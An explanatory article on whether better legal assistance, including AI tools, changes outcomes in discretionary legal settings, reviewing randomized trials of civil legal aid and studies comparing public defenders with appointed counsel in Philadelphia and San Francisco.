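# Does better AI legal assistance change case outcomes when decision-makers have wide discretion?

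## What would it mean for better legal help to change an outcome?

Legal assistance means advice, drafting, negotiation, and representation before a court or agency. About 20 million civil cases start in the United States each year, many of them evictions, debt claims and foreclosures. At least one party has no lawyer in 75% of these cases, according to *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) puts the number of Americans charged with misdemeanors, the less serious crimes, at about 13 million a year.

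AI systems can now research a point of law, draft a motion or write a complaint letter in minutes, for very little money. Whether the people who rely on them get better results also depends on the decision-maker, who may be a judge, a jury, a prosecutor, a hearing officer or a company answering a complaint. Decision-makers often have wide discretion, meaning they can lawfully reach different results on the same facts.

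### One case, four decisions

Ana, an invented defendant, is 23 and has no criminal record. A shop guard stops her with $70 of cosmetics in her bag, and the police arrest her. Her offense is a misdemeanor, which the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Adult Misdemeanor Cases* (2019) defines as a crime carrying at most a year in jail. Other states define the term slightly differently.

Bail is decided early in a case. In Alaska, for example, a jailed misdemeanor defendant has a first hearing within 24 hours of arrest, according to the Alaska Court System's *Steps in a Criminal Case*. A judge decides whether Ana goes home and on what terms, and has to guess whether she will come back to court. A lawyer who can tell the judge about her job and the aunt she lives with gives the judge some basis for that guess.

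When a prosecutor has probable cause, the decision whether to prosecute, and on what charge, "generally rests entirely in his discretion", as the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978). Agan and her co-authors studied how prosecutors in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston, use that discretion in nonviolent misdemeanor cases. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2021), the Colorado Department of Public Safety's summary of the study, reports that prosecutors dropped 21% of the cases at the first hearing. If they drop Ana's case then, she leaves without even an entry in the state's criminal records.

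If it is not, the prosecutor will probably offer her a plea agreement, in which she pleads guilty and the prosecutor reduces the charge or the penalty. Most cases end this way, and most misdemeanor and traffic cases end on the first or second court date, according to *Are you looking for information on the legal process for misdemeanor cases?* (2017), from Colorado's 18th Judicial District Attorney's Office. The prosecutor might also divert her into a program and drop the charge once she completes it, or withdraw the case. Discretion is not the only influence on these outcomes. *The role of case management in misdemeanor prosecution* (Graef and Ouss, 2025) examined more than 67,000 misdemeanor cases in Philadelphia and found that prosecutors differed in how well they handled routine tasks, such as passing evidence to the defense and managing witnesses, and that this skill was an important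 driver of conviction. Ana's case may collapse if the shop guard never turns up, regardless of what her lawyer has written.

The last stage is sentencing, where a judge can choose anything from a small fine to the legal maximum. This stage usually matters least for someone like Ana. In Suffolk County, 74% of prosecuted cases ended without a conviction, and only 3.3% of prosecuted defendants were sentenced to incarceration. Even an excellent sentencing memorandum would have had very little room to change outcomes there, whereas a good phone call to the prosecutor before the first hearing might have had a lot.

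### From the tool to the decision

For AI to help Ana, three things have to happen. First, the AI has to change the legal work, say by noticing that the guard's statement and the shop's receipt give different times. Second, the better work has to change what the decision-maker sees, so her lawyer has to put the discrepancy in a letter and the prosecutor has to read it. Third, the prosecutor has to act differently than he or she otherwise would have. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) similarly divide legal services into inputs (talent, hours, software), outputs (briefs, motions, contracts) and outcomes (the dispute resolved, the right protected). AI most directly improves outputs, but clients want outcomes.

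Better legal help can fail to change the outcome at any step. The letter may go unread, or the other side may answer it with an equally good one. The prosecutor may already have meant to drop the case, in which case Ana gets what she wanted but the AI has had no effect. Single success stories are therefore nearly worthless as evidence. Curl and his co-authors point out that even other lawyers often cannot tell whether a client won because of the lawyer's skill or in spite of it.

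It also limits how many outcomes any legal help can change. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, sort cases into hopeless ones, sure wins, and those in which representation makes the difference. Better help can change outcomes only in the third group, the marginal cases. If these make up a tenth of a court's docket, perfect legal help for everyone would change at most a tenth of the outcomes.

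The apparent effect of legal help also depends on what it replaces, and arguments about AI and the courts tend to confuse three comparisons. The first is between having a lawyer and having none, which is the usual question in American civil cases, where there is no general right to a free lawyer. The second is between a better lawyer and a worse one. It fits criminal cases more closely, since a defendant who faces jail and cannot afford a lawyer will normally have one appointed. The third, which bears directly on AI, is between having AI help and having whatever the same person would otherwise have had, such as a court's self-help desk, a public defender with too many files, or nothing. In debt collection it is very often nothing, and Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants lose by default because they never respond. An AI system that gets such a person to file an answer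 could matter a great deal even if its legal reasoning is mediocre, but the same system may add very little when a competent defense lawyer uses it. So we can't assume that AI will have a large effect because having a lawyer rather than none does, or a small effect because having a good lawyer rather than an average one does.

What counts as a better result varies with the case. In criminal cases, the main outcomes are dismissal, time in detention before trial, conviction and sentence length. In civil cases, they are eviction, money won or owed, and benefits granted or refused. Delay is also an outcome, and it can help or hurt: a month's delay lets a tenant facing eviction stay housed for longer, but leaves someone waiting for unemployment benefits without income for that month.

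### Why raw win rates mislead

Dozens of studies have tried to measure what lawyers achieve by comparing the win rates of people with and without them. Greiner and Pattanayak think almost none of these studies are credible.

People with lawyers can win more often than people without them even if the lawyers have no effect on outcomes. Suppose 200 people appeal against a refusal of benefits. Whether or not they have a lawyer, the half with strong cases win 80% of the time and the half with weak cases win 20% of the time. If lawyers take on 80 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones, their clients win 68% of the time and everyone else wins 32%. The whole gap comes from selection, because the lawyers took on more of the strong cases.

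Lawyers, clients and judges all influence which cases have a lawyer. Lawyers paid only if they win have reason to look for strong cases. Clients who manage to find a lawyer may be more persistent and articulate than those who don't, and might have done better anyway. In seven studies of American juvenile courts, children with lawyers were *more* likely to be locked up or removed from home than children without them. The more plausible explanation is that judges appointed lawyers in the cases they already expected to end badly, since it is hard to believe that the lawyers caused these outcomes. Researchers can try to adjust for such differences statistically, but court files rarely record effort, persistence, or what a judge privately thinks of a child. Because some kinds of selection make lawyers look more effective than they are and others do the reverse, the raw gap in outcomes may overstate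 or understate their effect.

The error could be substantial. A 2006 study of unemployment appeals in the Boston area attributed a gain of 19 to 24 percentage points to representation, but Greiner and Pattanayak's randomized trial in the same system a few years later found no sign of a large effect. The two measured slightly different things, since the earlier study counted only claimants who attended a hearing and the trial measured the effect of offering help. But excluding claimants who missed their hearings is also a flaw in the earlier design, because a lawyer may affect whether a client reaches the hearing.

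A randomized trial removes selection by letting chance decide who is offered a lawyer. Researchers can do this when a legal aid office has more eligible applicants than its lawyers can take. The two groups then differ only by the offer and by chance, and with enough people the chance differences mostly even out.

Where researchers cannot run a lottery, a court's own scheduling can sometimes substitute for one. In Suffolk County, supervisors schedule prosecutors to courtrooms roughly a week at a time, each prosecutor handles whatever cases come up that day, and defendants cannot ask for someone else. This allowed Agan and colleagues to compare similar defendants who happened to get lenient or strict prosecutors. The same method works for judges and public defenders. However, it measures effects only in cases that a lenient and a strict prosecutor would have handled differently, which were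 about 10% of the Suffolk sample. Even in those cases, a better letter might not change the outcome.

### Reading the results

Trials usually report the effect of offering help, which is the difference in outcomes between people offered help and people not offered it, whether or not they used it. Suppose a legal aid office randomly offers lawyers to 100 of 200 tenants. Sixty accept, and ten of the other 100 find a lawyer elsewhere. If 50 tenants in the first group and 40 in the second keep their homes, the effect of the offer is 10 percentage points. But the offer raised the share of tenants with a lawyer by only 50 percentage points, from 10% to 60%. If it affected outcomes only through those lawyers, then having a lawyer raised the chance of keeping a home by about 20 percentage points for tenants who would have a lawyer only if offered one.

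That last step needs assumptions, and Greiner and Pattanayak are wary of it. They object much more strongly to simply comparing people who used a lawyer with people who did not, which many readers asked them to do. That comparison would reintroduce selection bias, and they write that they have never run it and do not intend to. The gap between offer and use is often wide. In an earlier New York housing trial, 44% of the tenants offered a lawyer went without one, and in the Boston trial, probably around 39% of the people whom the clinic did not offer a lawyer found help elsewhere. With AI the gap could be even wider, since a court can offer people a chatbot but can hardly make them use it, or stop people who weren't offered it from using a different one.

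A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, and confusing it with a percent change can make an effect look much larger or smaller than it is. Agan and her co-authors found that marginal defendants whose cases the prosecutor dropped were 29 percentage points less likely to face a new criminal complaint within two years. They also report this as a 53% reduction, since the rate fell from roughly 55% to 26%.

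Some studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. Say eight defendants receive sentences of 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 months. The average is 5 months and the standard deviation is 2, so a lawyer who cuts a sentence by one month has an effect of half a standard deviation. Readers can use this unit to compare effects on jail time with effects on damages, but not to judge whether the month mattered.

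Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size detects an effect that exists. If AI help raised a win rate from 50% to 60%, a trial with 100 people in each group would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the change by the usual standard. With 400 in each group, the chance would be about 80%. A small trial that finds no effect therefore doesn't rule one out. Greiner and Pattanayak checked their own result by simulating thousands of trials under different assumed effects. With an assumed gain of 10 percentage points, about 20% of the simulated trials showed a gap as small as theirs. With a gain of 15 points, only about 5% did. Their data are therefore strong evidence against a very large benefit but fairly weak evidence against a moderate one.

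### Where the room to choose lies

Federal sentencing is the best-documented example of wide discretion. Judges start from guidelines that set a range of months based on the offense and the defendant's criminal record. The Supreme Court made these guidelines advisory in 2005 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Annual Report 2025*), and differences between judges then grew in most of the 30 cities that the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) examined. In fiscal year 2025, 51.5% of federal sentences fell within the range, according to the commission's table *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. The share was 69.8% for immigration crimes and 29.0% for drug trafficking. In 17.2% of all cases, judges used their general sentencing powers to go below the range when the prosecution had neither proposed nor agreed to it. These cases are the first place to look for the influence of a defense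 lawyer's argument.

Prosecutors have at least as much discretion when they choose charges and make plea offers, and fewer people watch them do it. These choices matter more because so many cases end in guilty pleas. According to the commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*, 96.3% of federal defendants sentenced for fraud, theft or embezzlement in 2025 had pleaded guilty. Officials also have wide discretion over asylum. US law provides that they *may* grant it to a person who qualifies, and much depends on whether they believe the applicant's story. In settlements, the parties can agree to almost anything. Legal work can improve the terms for one side without persuading anyone, because the side that faces higher costs from fighting on tends to accept worse terms.

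Judges have little discretion in some cases. For example, a judge will generally approve an uncontested divorce if the spouses agree and the papers are in order. Filing rules can leave even less discretion. A person who opens a bankruptcy case with a short petition has fourteen days to file a full schedule of assets and debts. Legal help can still determine the outcome of such cases by getting the right papers filed on time. New York's check-box form for answering a debt lawsuit asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a defense based on the other side's unreasonable delay in suing. Someone who leaves that box blank because they don't understand it may give up a defense before a judge has looked at the case.

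## What have randomized trials of free civil legal help found?

Only a handful of American studies have randomly assigned free civil legal help. They cover evictions in New York, Massachusetts and Memphis, unemployment benefits in Boston, and divorce in Philadelphia. Lawyers or supervised law students provided the help, which included things no drafting tool does, such as bargaining with a landlord's lawyer at the courthouse. Still, these trials are the best evidence on how often good legal help changes the outcome for an ordinary person. Their results range from no detectable gain to a fivefold rise in success.

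### New York tenants and Boston claimants

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomized trial in Manhattan's housing court, where landlords sue tenants over unpaid rent. Starting in September 1993, a paralegal approached people in line at the clerk's office, and a legal aid lawyer interviewed the poor tenants who wanted help. A slip in a numbered envelope then assigned each tenant to one of two groups of 134. Tenants in the control group returned to their places in line. The project was supposed to find each of the others a volunteer lawyer, usually from a large corporate firm, whom legal aid staff would coach through the case.

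Offering tenants a lawyer reduced the share who had judgments entered against them by 20 percentage points (32%, compared with 52% in the other group). Tenants offered a lawyer were also less likely to lose by failing to appear (16% compared with 28%), and more likely to get an agreement that the landlord would make repairs or reduce the rent. Their cases took longer (111 days compared with 82), but fewer of them came back to court after judgment, for example to ask for a delay in the eviction.

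The paper's headline figures instead compare tenants with a lawyer, 22% of whom had judgments against them, to tenants without one, 51% of whom did. This comparison is open to selection bias. Only 75 of the 134 tenants in the group offered help got a lawyer, mostly because the project first sorted cases by whether they needed a lawyer, a paralegal, or only advice. Tenants with easier cases were therefore more likely to go without a lawyer, which would make lawyers look less useful than they were. Dividing the 20-point effect of the offer by the 52-point difference in representation gives an effect of about 38 points for having a lawyer. That is probably too high, since some tenants without lawyers may have benefited from advice or a paralegal. The 20-point effect of the offer is the most reliable estimate.

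This result comes from cases in which a legal aid lawyer already thought help would be useful, so the effect on an average tenant may be smaller. A judgment also doesn't always lead to an eviction, and the researchers had no money to find out who eventually moved. More recently, *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court* also found fewer judgments for possession among tenants who gained lawyers between 2016 and 2019. It relies on the gradual roll-out of New York's citywide program of free lawyers for low-income tenants, rather than on a lottery.

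The Boston trial, by Greiner and Pattanayak, had much less encouraging results. Between 2008 and 2010, 207 people phoned the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a well-regarded student clinic, for help with a hearing about unemployment benefits. The clinic offered to represent 78 of them and gave the other 129 the phone numbers of other organizations. Of those offered representation, 76% won, compared with 72% of the others, a gap of 5 percentage points before rounding. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −6 to 16 points. A statistical model that used the claimants' backgrounds narrowed it to −6 to 9 points.

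The clinic's offer of representation slowed cases down, from an average of 37 days between interview and decision to 53. About a third of the clinic's clients had been wrongly refused benefits and would eventually win, so many of them spent an extra two weeks without an income. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that, in purely financial terms, the clients might have been better off without the offer. That seems too pessimistic, because winners receive back pay, so the delay postpones their money without reducing it, and even a small rise in the win rate could outweigh a two-week wait. People whose employers were appealing could even gain from delay, because benefits continue until the decision. In 13 such cases the claimant eventually lost, and the clinic's delay would have brought a median of about $1,500 in extra benefits, some of which the state would later try to recover.

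The trial also provides little evidence about the effect of having any representative. More than 90% of the people the clinic offered to help had one, but so did probably 39% of the others. Dividing the 5-point effect by the difference between these rates, as before, gives about 9 points, with a range from roughly −12 to 31.

### Two eviction courts in Massachusetts

The most puzzling results come from two randomized trials that the same researchers ran in the same state, both on eviction cases. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports the trial in a general district court. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports the other, which involved 184 households, most of whose lawsuits ended up in a specialized housing court. In both trials, tenants facing a lawsuit first attended a class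 on eviction procedure, where legal aid staff helped them fill out an answer to the lawsuit and a request for the landlord's evidence. A lottery then decided which tenants would be offered a lawyer for the whole case.

In the district court, 66% of the 76 households that were offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with 38% of the 53 that were not. Households offered a lawyer saved an average of 9.4 months' rent relative to what the landlord claimed, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

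In the housing court trial, 33% of the 85 households offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with 34% of the 99 others. The first group saved 1.8 months' rent and the second saved 1.6. Lawyers spent an average of 12.4 hours on each case in the first group and an estimated 1.7 hours in the second. The researchers detected no difference in outcomes, even though the first group received about seven times as much of a lawyer's time. Two other results hinted at a benefit, but either could easily be due to chance. Among people who came for help before the landlord had sued, 50% of those offered a lawyer ended up in court, compared with 60% of the rest, and tenants who had to leave got about a month longer to do so if they had been offered a lawyer.

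The district court's comparison group is the most relevant to AI, because it is the closest any of these trials comes to testing good paperwork without anyone to argue the case. These tenants received instruction and properly completed forms, but 96% of them had no lawyer after that, and 62% of the group lost their homes. The trial cannot show how much the instruction and forms helped, because everyone got them. It does show that in some courts a lawyer can add a great deal beyond them.

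In Philadelphia, by contrast, the main obstacle was paperwork. *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Degnan, Ferriss, Greiner and Sommers, 2021) reports a trial in which 311 low-income people who wanted a divorce were randomly assigned either a volunteer lawyer or minimal help. Three years later, 46% of those assigned a lawyer had ended their marriages in the proper court, compared with 9% of the others. Judges rarely have much to decide in an uncontested divorce, so the lawyers probably helped mainly by getting people through a complicated procedure.

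### What a small trial can miss

The Philadelphia gap is far too large to be due to chance. Most of the other results are close to the smallest difference that a trial of their size can detect, and that difference is surprisingly large.

In a trial with 100 people in each group, half of whom would win without help, chance alone makes each group's win rate vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100). The difference between the two groups has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 times its standard deviation, or 14 points in this trial. If the true effect were 14 points, the observed difference would reach that threshold only about half the time, because chance lowers the observed difference as often as it raises it. For the observed difference to reach the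 threshold 80% of the time, the usual standard for a reliable trial, the true effect must be about 2.8 × 7.1, or 20 points.

A gain half that size would still be a remarkable success for legal help, but a trial this small would usually miss it. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so reliably detecting a 5-point gain would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. The effect is even harder to detect when many people don't take up the offer of help, because the offer then has a smaller effect than the help itself.

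The table applies the same arithmetic to four of the trials. The ranges for the three eviction trials are calculated directly from the published percentages.

| Trial | Offered / not offered | Good outcome | Rate if offered / not offered | Gain in points (95% range) | Gain it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York evictions | 134 / 134 | No judgment against the tenant | 68% / 48% | 20 (8 to 32) | 17 |
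| Boston unemployment benefits | 78 / 129 | Claimant wins | 76% / 72% | 5 (−6 to 16) | 18 |
| Massachusetts district court | 76 / 53 | Household keeps the home | 66% / 38% | 28 (11 to 45) | 24 |
| Massachusetts housing court | 85 / 99 | Household keeps the home | 33% / 34% | −1 (−15 to 13) | 20 |

The results from Boston and the housing court are therefore compatible with gains that most legal aid offices would consider worthwhile. Greiner and colleagues give a narrower range for the housing court, from 9 points in one direction to 7 in the other, but it depends on a statistical model. The positive results also call for some caution, because small trials can detect an effect only when the observed difference is large, so those that find one tend to exaggerate it. The true effect in the district court could easily be 15 points.

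Greiner and colleagues accept that their trial could detect only large effects, but argue that only large effects matter, because legal aid offices turn away so many people that a modest gain may not justify 12 hours of a lawyer's time. That argument is reasonable for lawyers but doesn't apply to AI. If help costs a few dollars per case, a gain of 3 points may be well worth having, and none of these four trials could have detected a gain that small.

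### Why the results differ

Chance could just about explain the difference between the New York and Boston results, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between the two Massachusetts eviction courts. If lawyers had the same effect in both courts, a gap of at least 29 points would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

The results differ partly because the comparison groups already had different amounts of help. In the housing court, tenants who were not offered a full-time lawyer could use a "lawyer for the day", who would meet them in the hallway, negotiate with the landlord and join them in mediation. More than half of those whose cases reached court did so. The district court had no such service. In New York, only 4% of the comparison group found a lawyer, whereas in Boston a large minority found some kind of representative. The two trials with disappointing results are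 the ones where the offer least changed the help people had. But this can't fully explain the housing court result, because about a third of the comparison group's tenants whose cases reached court still had no lawyer. If having a lawyer had mattered as much there as in the district court, the two groups' outcomes should probably have differed at least somewhat.

The tribunals also differed. In a Boston unemployment hearing, an official had already gathered the documents, the hearing officer questioned each witness first, and claimants could simply tell their story. Some hearing officers didn't read the representatives' briefs until after drafting a decision, if at all, because they worried about confusing argument with evidence. Better writing could have little influence on those officers' decisions. Greiner and Pattanayak raise the possibility that a lawyer could lose a case the claimant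 would have won alone, if the hearing officer leaves the questioning to the lawyer.

In the housing court, almost nobody saw the judge before meeting with a court employee called a housing specialist. The specialists explained the law, investigated the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If the parties still did not settle, the judge pressed them to. Only 7 of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence. This left lawyers few opportunities to make a difference. An early experiment in juvenile courts had similarly found that lawyers helped in one court but not in another.

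Equal results for people with and without lawyers may only mean that a court is equally hard on both. Greiner and colleagues consider whether the housing court was simply fair to people without lawyers, but they are not fully convinced, for good reason. If the court's staff had been making up for the lack of a lawyer, its tenants should have done about as well as the district court tenants with lawyers, two thirds of whom kept their homes. Only a third of the housing court tenants did, much like the district court tenants without lawyers. This comparison is risky because the two groups of tenants had different cases.

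Lawyers made a 20-point difference in the New York trial, even though the chief judge there had assigned all the cases to three judges known for being fair and willing to help tenants without lawyers. This is further evidence against the idea that helpful courts make lawyers unnecessary.

The trials also recruited people differently. The Boston claimants and the housing court tenants had called a legal aid office themselves, while in New York the paralegal approached the tenants. The legal aid office in the district court trial wrote to tenants soon after their landlords sued, then entered into the lottery only those whose outcomes it thought a lawyer could improve. People organized enough to seek out help may need it least. Among the Boston callers who were appealing against a refusal of benefits, 65% of those without an offer from the clinic won, compared with about 47% of everyone in Massachusetts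 who brought such an appeal in 2009. Some of that gap may come from help the callers found elsewhere, but some probably reflects differences between them and other claimants.

Choosing marginal cases may matter even more. The legal aid office in the housing court trial thought its result was due to how little screening it had done. Greiner and colleagues replied that a mixture of hopeless and marginal cases should still have produced some difference, and that the two groups' outcomes were almost identical. This reply is weak because the trial had so few cases. If one household in five had a marginal case and a lawyer changed the outcome in half of those, the true effect would be 10 percentage points, and the trial could easily have found no difference.

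The lawyers also differed in style, which Greiner and colleagues find the most interesting explanation. The housing court lawyers avoided confrontation. Households offered these lawyers filed an average of 0.18 motions before judgment, and 18% demanded a jury trial. In the district court, the figures were 1.4 motions and 81%. Yet 74% of the district court's comparison group also demanded a jury, usually with the help of the class, and it did them little good. The researchers suspect that the demand worked as a threat only when a lawyer was there to carry it out. If so, tools that help people file the same documents as a lawyer would may achieve less than a lawyer does. When a tenant without a lawyer demands a jury, the landlord's attorney may reasonably expect the tenant to give in before the trial.

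Nobody has properly tested any of these explanations, because nobody randomized the courts, the screening or the lawyers' tactics. The difference in screening and the lawyer-for-the-day service seem the most likely, because both would shrink the measured effect even if the lawyers were equally good.

### Lawyers who bring money

A lawyer may also change an outcome without winning any legal argument. Legal aid staff in New York told Seron and colleagues that they had made a difference partly by working out how much rent the tenant owed and by pursuing the welfare agency, which had sometimes underpaid or sent the money to the wrong landlord. The largest eviction trial suggests that this sort of help can matter more than anything a lawyer says in court.

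Caspi and Rafkin (2024), in *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, worked with a nonprofit in Memphis, Tennessee, that offered lawyers to 307 randomly chosen tenants. The 833 tenants in the comparison group received only a little information about their rights. Hardly any of them would otherwise have had a lawyer: in the surrounding county, 91% of landlords have one in eviction cases and 5% of tenants do. According to the October 2024 draft, having a lawyer reduced the share of tenants with an eviction judgment within 180 days by 22.5 points, from 61%. The 95% interval is 13 to 32 points. Lawyers also cut the average amount that tenants owed under a judgment by about half, or $1,200. (These are estimates for having a lawyer, not for being offered one.)

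That result is striking because the law there favors landlords and a tenant who owes rent has few defenses. But for most of 2022, a $100 million pandemic program was paying tenants' overdue rent, and lawyers could help their clients get the money. A landlord who is about to be paid has much less reason to insist on a judgment.

The program closed in January 2023. Caspi and Rafkin's figures imply that a lawyer reduced eviction judgments by about 37 points while it was open and by 8 points afterwards. The 23-point figure is an average over the two periods.

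Nobody randomized the closing date, so something else might have changed at the same time. Caspi and Rafkin nevertheless make a good case that the money was the main reason:

- While the program was open, lawyers raised a tenant's chance of receiving rental aid by about 24 points.
- If the analysis holds receipt of aid constant, the lawyers' effect in that period falls by about two thirds, to roughly its level after the program closed.
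- The groups of tenants for whom lawyers did most to secure aid were also the groups for whom they prevented the most judgments.
- Adjusting for changes in who applied makes the difference between the two periods larger, not smaller.

Controlling for aid could bias the estimate, because tenants who received aid may have differed from those who did not. Caspi and Rafkin therefore also used changes in the aid program's backlog, which affected a tenant's chance of receiving aid but had little to do with the tenant's case. With this method, they attributed, if anything, a slightly larger share of the lawyers' effect to the aid.

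Caspi and Rafkin's theory of bargaining helps explain the pattern. If a lawyer only makes the tenant a tougher negotiator, the tenant gets a larger share of the settlement's value, but the same cases settle. For fewer cases to end in a judgment, the lawyer has to change what the two sides are bargaining over, and several thousand dollars in rental aid from a third party does that well. The aid may not be enough without a lawyer, however. Caspi and Rafkin point to two other studies in which rental aid alone had only small effects on evictions. One possible reason is that a lawyer can get the case postponed until the payment arrives.

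The lawyers may still have helped tenants after the program closed. The 95% interval for that period runs from about −6 to 22 points, and the data could reliably detect only an effect of about 19 points or more. This is the same problem as in Boston and the housing court, even though the full trial had more than a thousand tenants. Lawyers reduced the number of judgments in the first 30 days, so they probably gave some tenants more time.

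The Memphis results are somewhat encouraging for AI. Finding an aid program, checking whether a tenant qualifies and completing the application all follow fairly clear rules. An AI tool that did these tasks well might prevent more evictions than one that wrote excellent motions, but only where tenants have a program to apply to.

Court records may also leave out much of what people want from a lawyer. After the rental aid had ended, Caspi and Rafkin gave 227 applicants a series of choices between a lawyer and cash, with real money at stake. On average, the tenants valued a lawyer at $691, about twice what one cost. Although applicants' monthly income averaged only about $1,400, 42% preferred a lawyer to $1,000. They somewhat overestimated how much a lawyer would help, but the average was still above $600 after correcting for this. Asked why they wanted a lawyer, 63% said a lawyer would reduce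 their stress, and only 39% said a lawyer could fight the eviction in court.

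## How much does a better defense lawyer change a criminal case?

Defendants who face jail normally get a lawyer even if they cannot pay, so researchers cannot run a trial in which half of them have no lawyer. Researchers can instead compare defendants who got different lawyers by chance. That comparison suits the question about AI fairly well, because many defendants would get help from AI through a lawyer they already have.

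### One murder case in five

About 95% of people charged with murder in Philadelphia cannot afford a lawyer. From April 1993, a court clerk listed these defendants in order of arrival and sent every fifth one to the Defender Association, the city's nonprofit public defender office. Judges chose private lawyers, known as appointed counsel, for the other four. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this rotation to compare the outcomes of 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The two groups were similar in age, race, neighborhood and criminal record, as expected if nobody was steering particular cases to particular lawyers.

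Many defendants later changed lawyers because the Defender Association had a conflict of interest (it might once have represented a witness, for example) or because they found the money to hire someone. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, 59% of the defendants sent to the association had one of its lawyers, compared with 16% of the others. Anderson and Heaton therefore divided the differences in outcomes between the groups by 44 percentage points, as in the New York housing calculation, to get the effect of actually having a public defender. They also ran a version that adjusts for the charges and the defendant's background.

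| Outcome | Rota chose appointed counsel | Rota chose public defender | Effect of having a public defender | Same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −2 points | −4 points |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −5 points | −11 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −15 points | −16 points |
| Expected time served | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years | −2.6 years |
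| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | +24 points | +21 points |

The paper's headline results come from the last column: public defenders cut murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. (Expected time served is a projection, based on how long earlier prisoners of similar ages with similar sentences stayed in prison.)

The result for life sentences is strong. It barely changes with the adjustment, and it also appears when Anderson and Heaton compare defendants in the same case. The result for murder convictions is much weaker. Without the adjustment, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of 6. With it, the fall is only just statistically significant, and it would not be significant after correcting for the number of outcomes the researchers examined. Public defenders may well have prevented murder convictions, but the study doesn't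 establish that they did.

When Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by the lawyers they ended up with, adjusting for everything the court files recorded, public defenders seemed to reduce life sentences by only 5 percentage points. This method alone would have missed most of the benefit, because defendants with public defenders differed from the others in ways the files didn't record. Earlier studies of defense lawyers mostly used the same method, and many found small differences or none.

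The row on guilty pleas suggests how the public defenders did it. Their clients were about as likely as appointed counsel's to be found guilty of something, but they pleaded guilty much more often. Anderson and Heaton interpret this to mean that public defenders persuaded clients to accept a lesser charge, while appointed counsel took similar clients to trial and lost. A murder defendant in his early twenties may need a lot of persuading to accept years in prison. The public defenders met with their clients repeatedly to build the trust this required, whereas one lawyer who took court appointments told the researchers that "time with the client was highly overrated."

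### What else the public defenders had

The lawyers in the rota worked under different conditions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of lawyer quality. Two public defenders worked on each of their office's cases from the start. They could call on investigators and on mitigation specialists, often social workers, who document a defendant's life history to argue for a lighter sentence. A mental health expert routinely examined each client, and the office could pay for other experts without asking a judge.

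Most appointed lawyers practiced alone, although the court often named two when a death sentence was possible. They had to ask a judge for permission and court funds to hire an expert or an investigator, and judges sometimes refused. The court paid them a flat $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court, so five full days of trial paid as much as all the preparation for it. In federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but did not, defense lawyers spent a median of 436 hours. A Philadelphia lawyer who spent that long preparing would have earned less than $5 an hour.

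Judges also chose which lawyers to appoint. Some of the lawyers and judges Anderson and Heaton interviewed thought this discouraged appointed counsel from asking for experts or filing many motions, because a lawyer who slowed down the court might not get another case. Others denied it. Anderson had worked for the Defender Association for eight years, which is a reason for some caution about the interviews, though it could hardly have affected the rota or the sentences.

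The Philadelphia study compared a well-staffed team with badly paid lawyers working mostly alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from better legal analysis. The same analysis without the investigators, meetings and salaries might have achieved far less.

### When the gap in resources is smaller

The comparison is more even in San Francisco. When the police arrest several people over the same incident, the public defender's office normally represents only one of them, since each may want to blame the others. Private lawyers from a rotating list represent the rest. Under state bar guidelines, these lawyers should earn about as much as public defenders with similar skill and experience. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compares 7,164 co-defendants in cases from 2006 to 2016.

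Having a public defender lowered the chance of conviction by 3.9 percentage points, from an average of 61%. It lowered the chance of a prison sentence by 1.8 points, from an average of 8%, and shortened prison terms by about 10%, counting no prison as a term of zero.

Assignment is less clearly random here than in Philadelphia. A public defender has about an hour to read the charges and police reports, talk to the defendants and choose one. The head of the office said it tried to take whoever was in the most trouble, while representatives of the local bar association suspected it took the easier cases. Shem-Tov found no difference between the chosen defendants and the others in charges, criminal record, age or race. This is reassuring, but the public defender may have chosen based on something a defendant said that isn't in the court records.

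Co-defendants can also affect one another's outcomes. If a public defender gets illegally seized evidence thrown out, everyone in the case may benefit, so the study would understate the public defender's effect. The study could overstate that effect if a public defender wins a client a good deal in exchange for testimony against the others.

The public defenders did better despite having a median of 6 years' experience, compared with 22 for the private lawyers. They had attended higher-ranked law schools, and they also worked in an office that supported them. They could ask colleagues for advice, and the office promoted checklists for handling a case. It also moved clients between lawyers as cases progressed, and the lawyer who finished a case often had more experience than the one who started it. An AI tool could give some of this shared knowledge to a lawyer who works alone.

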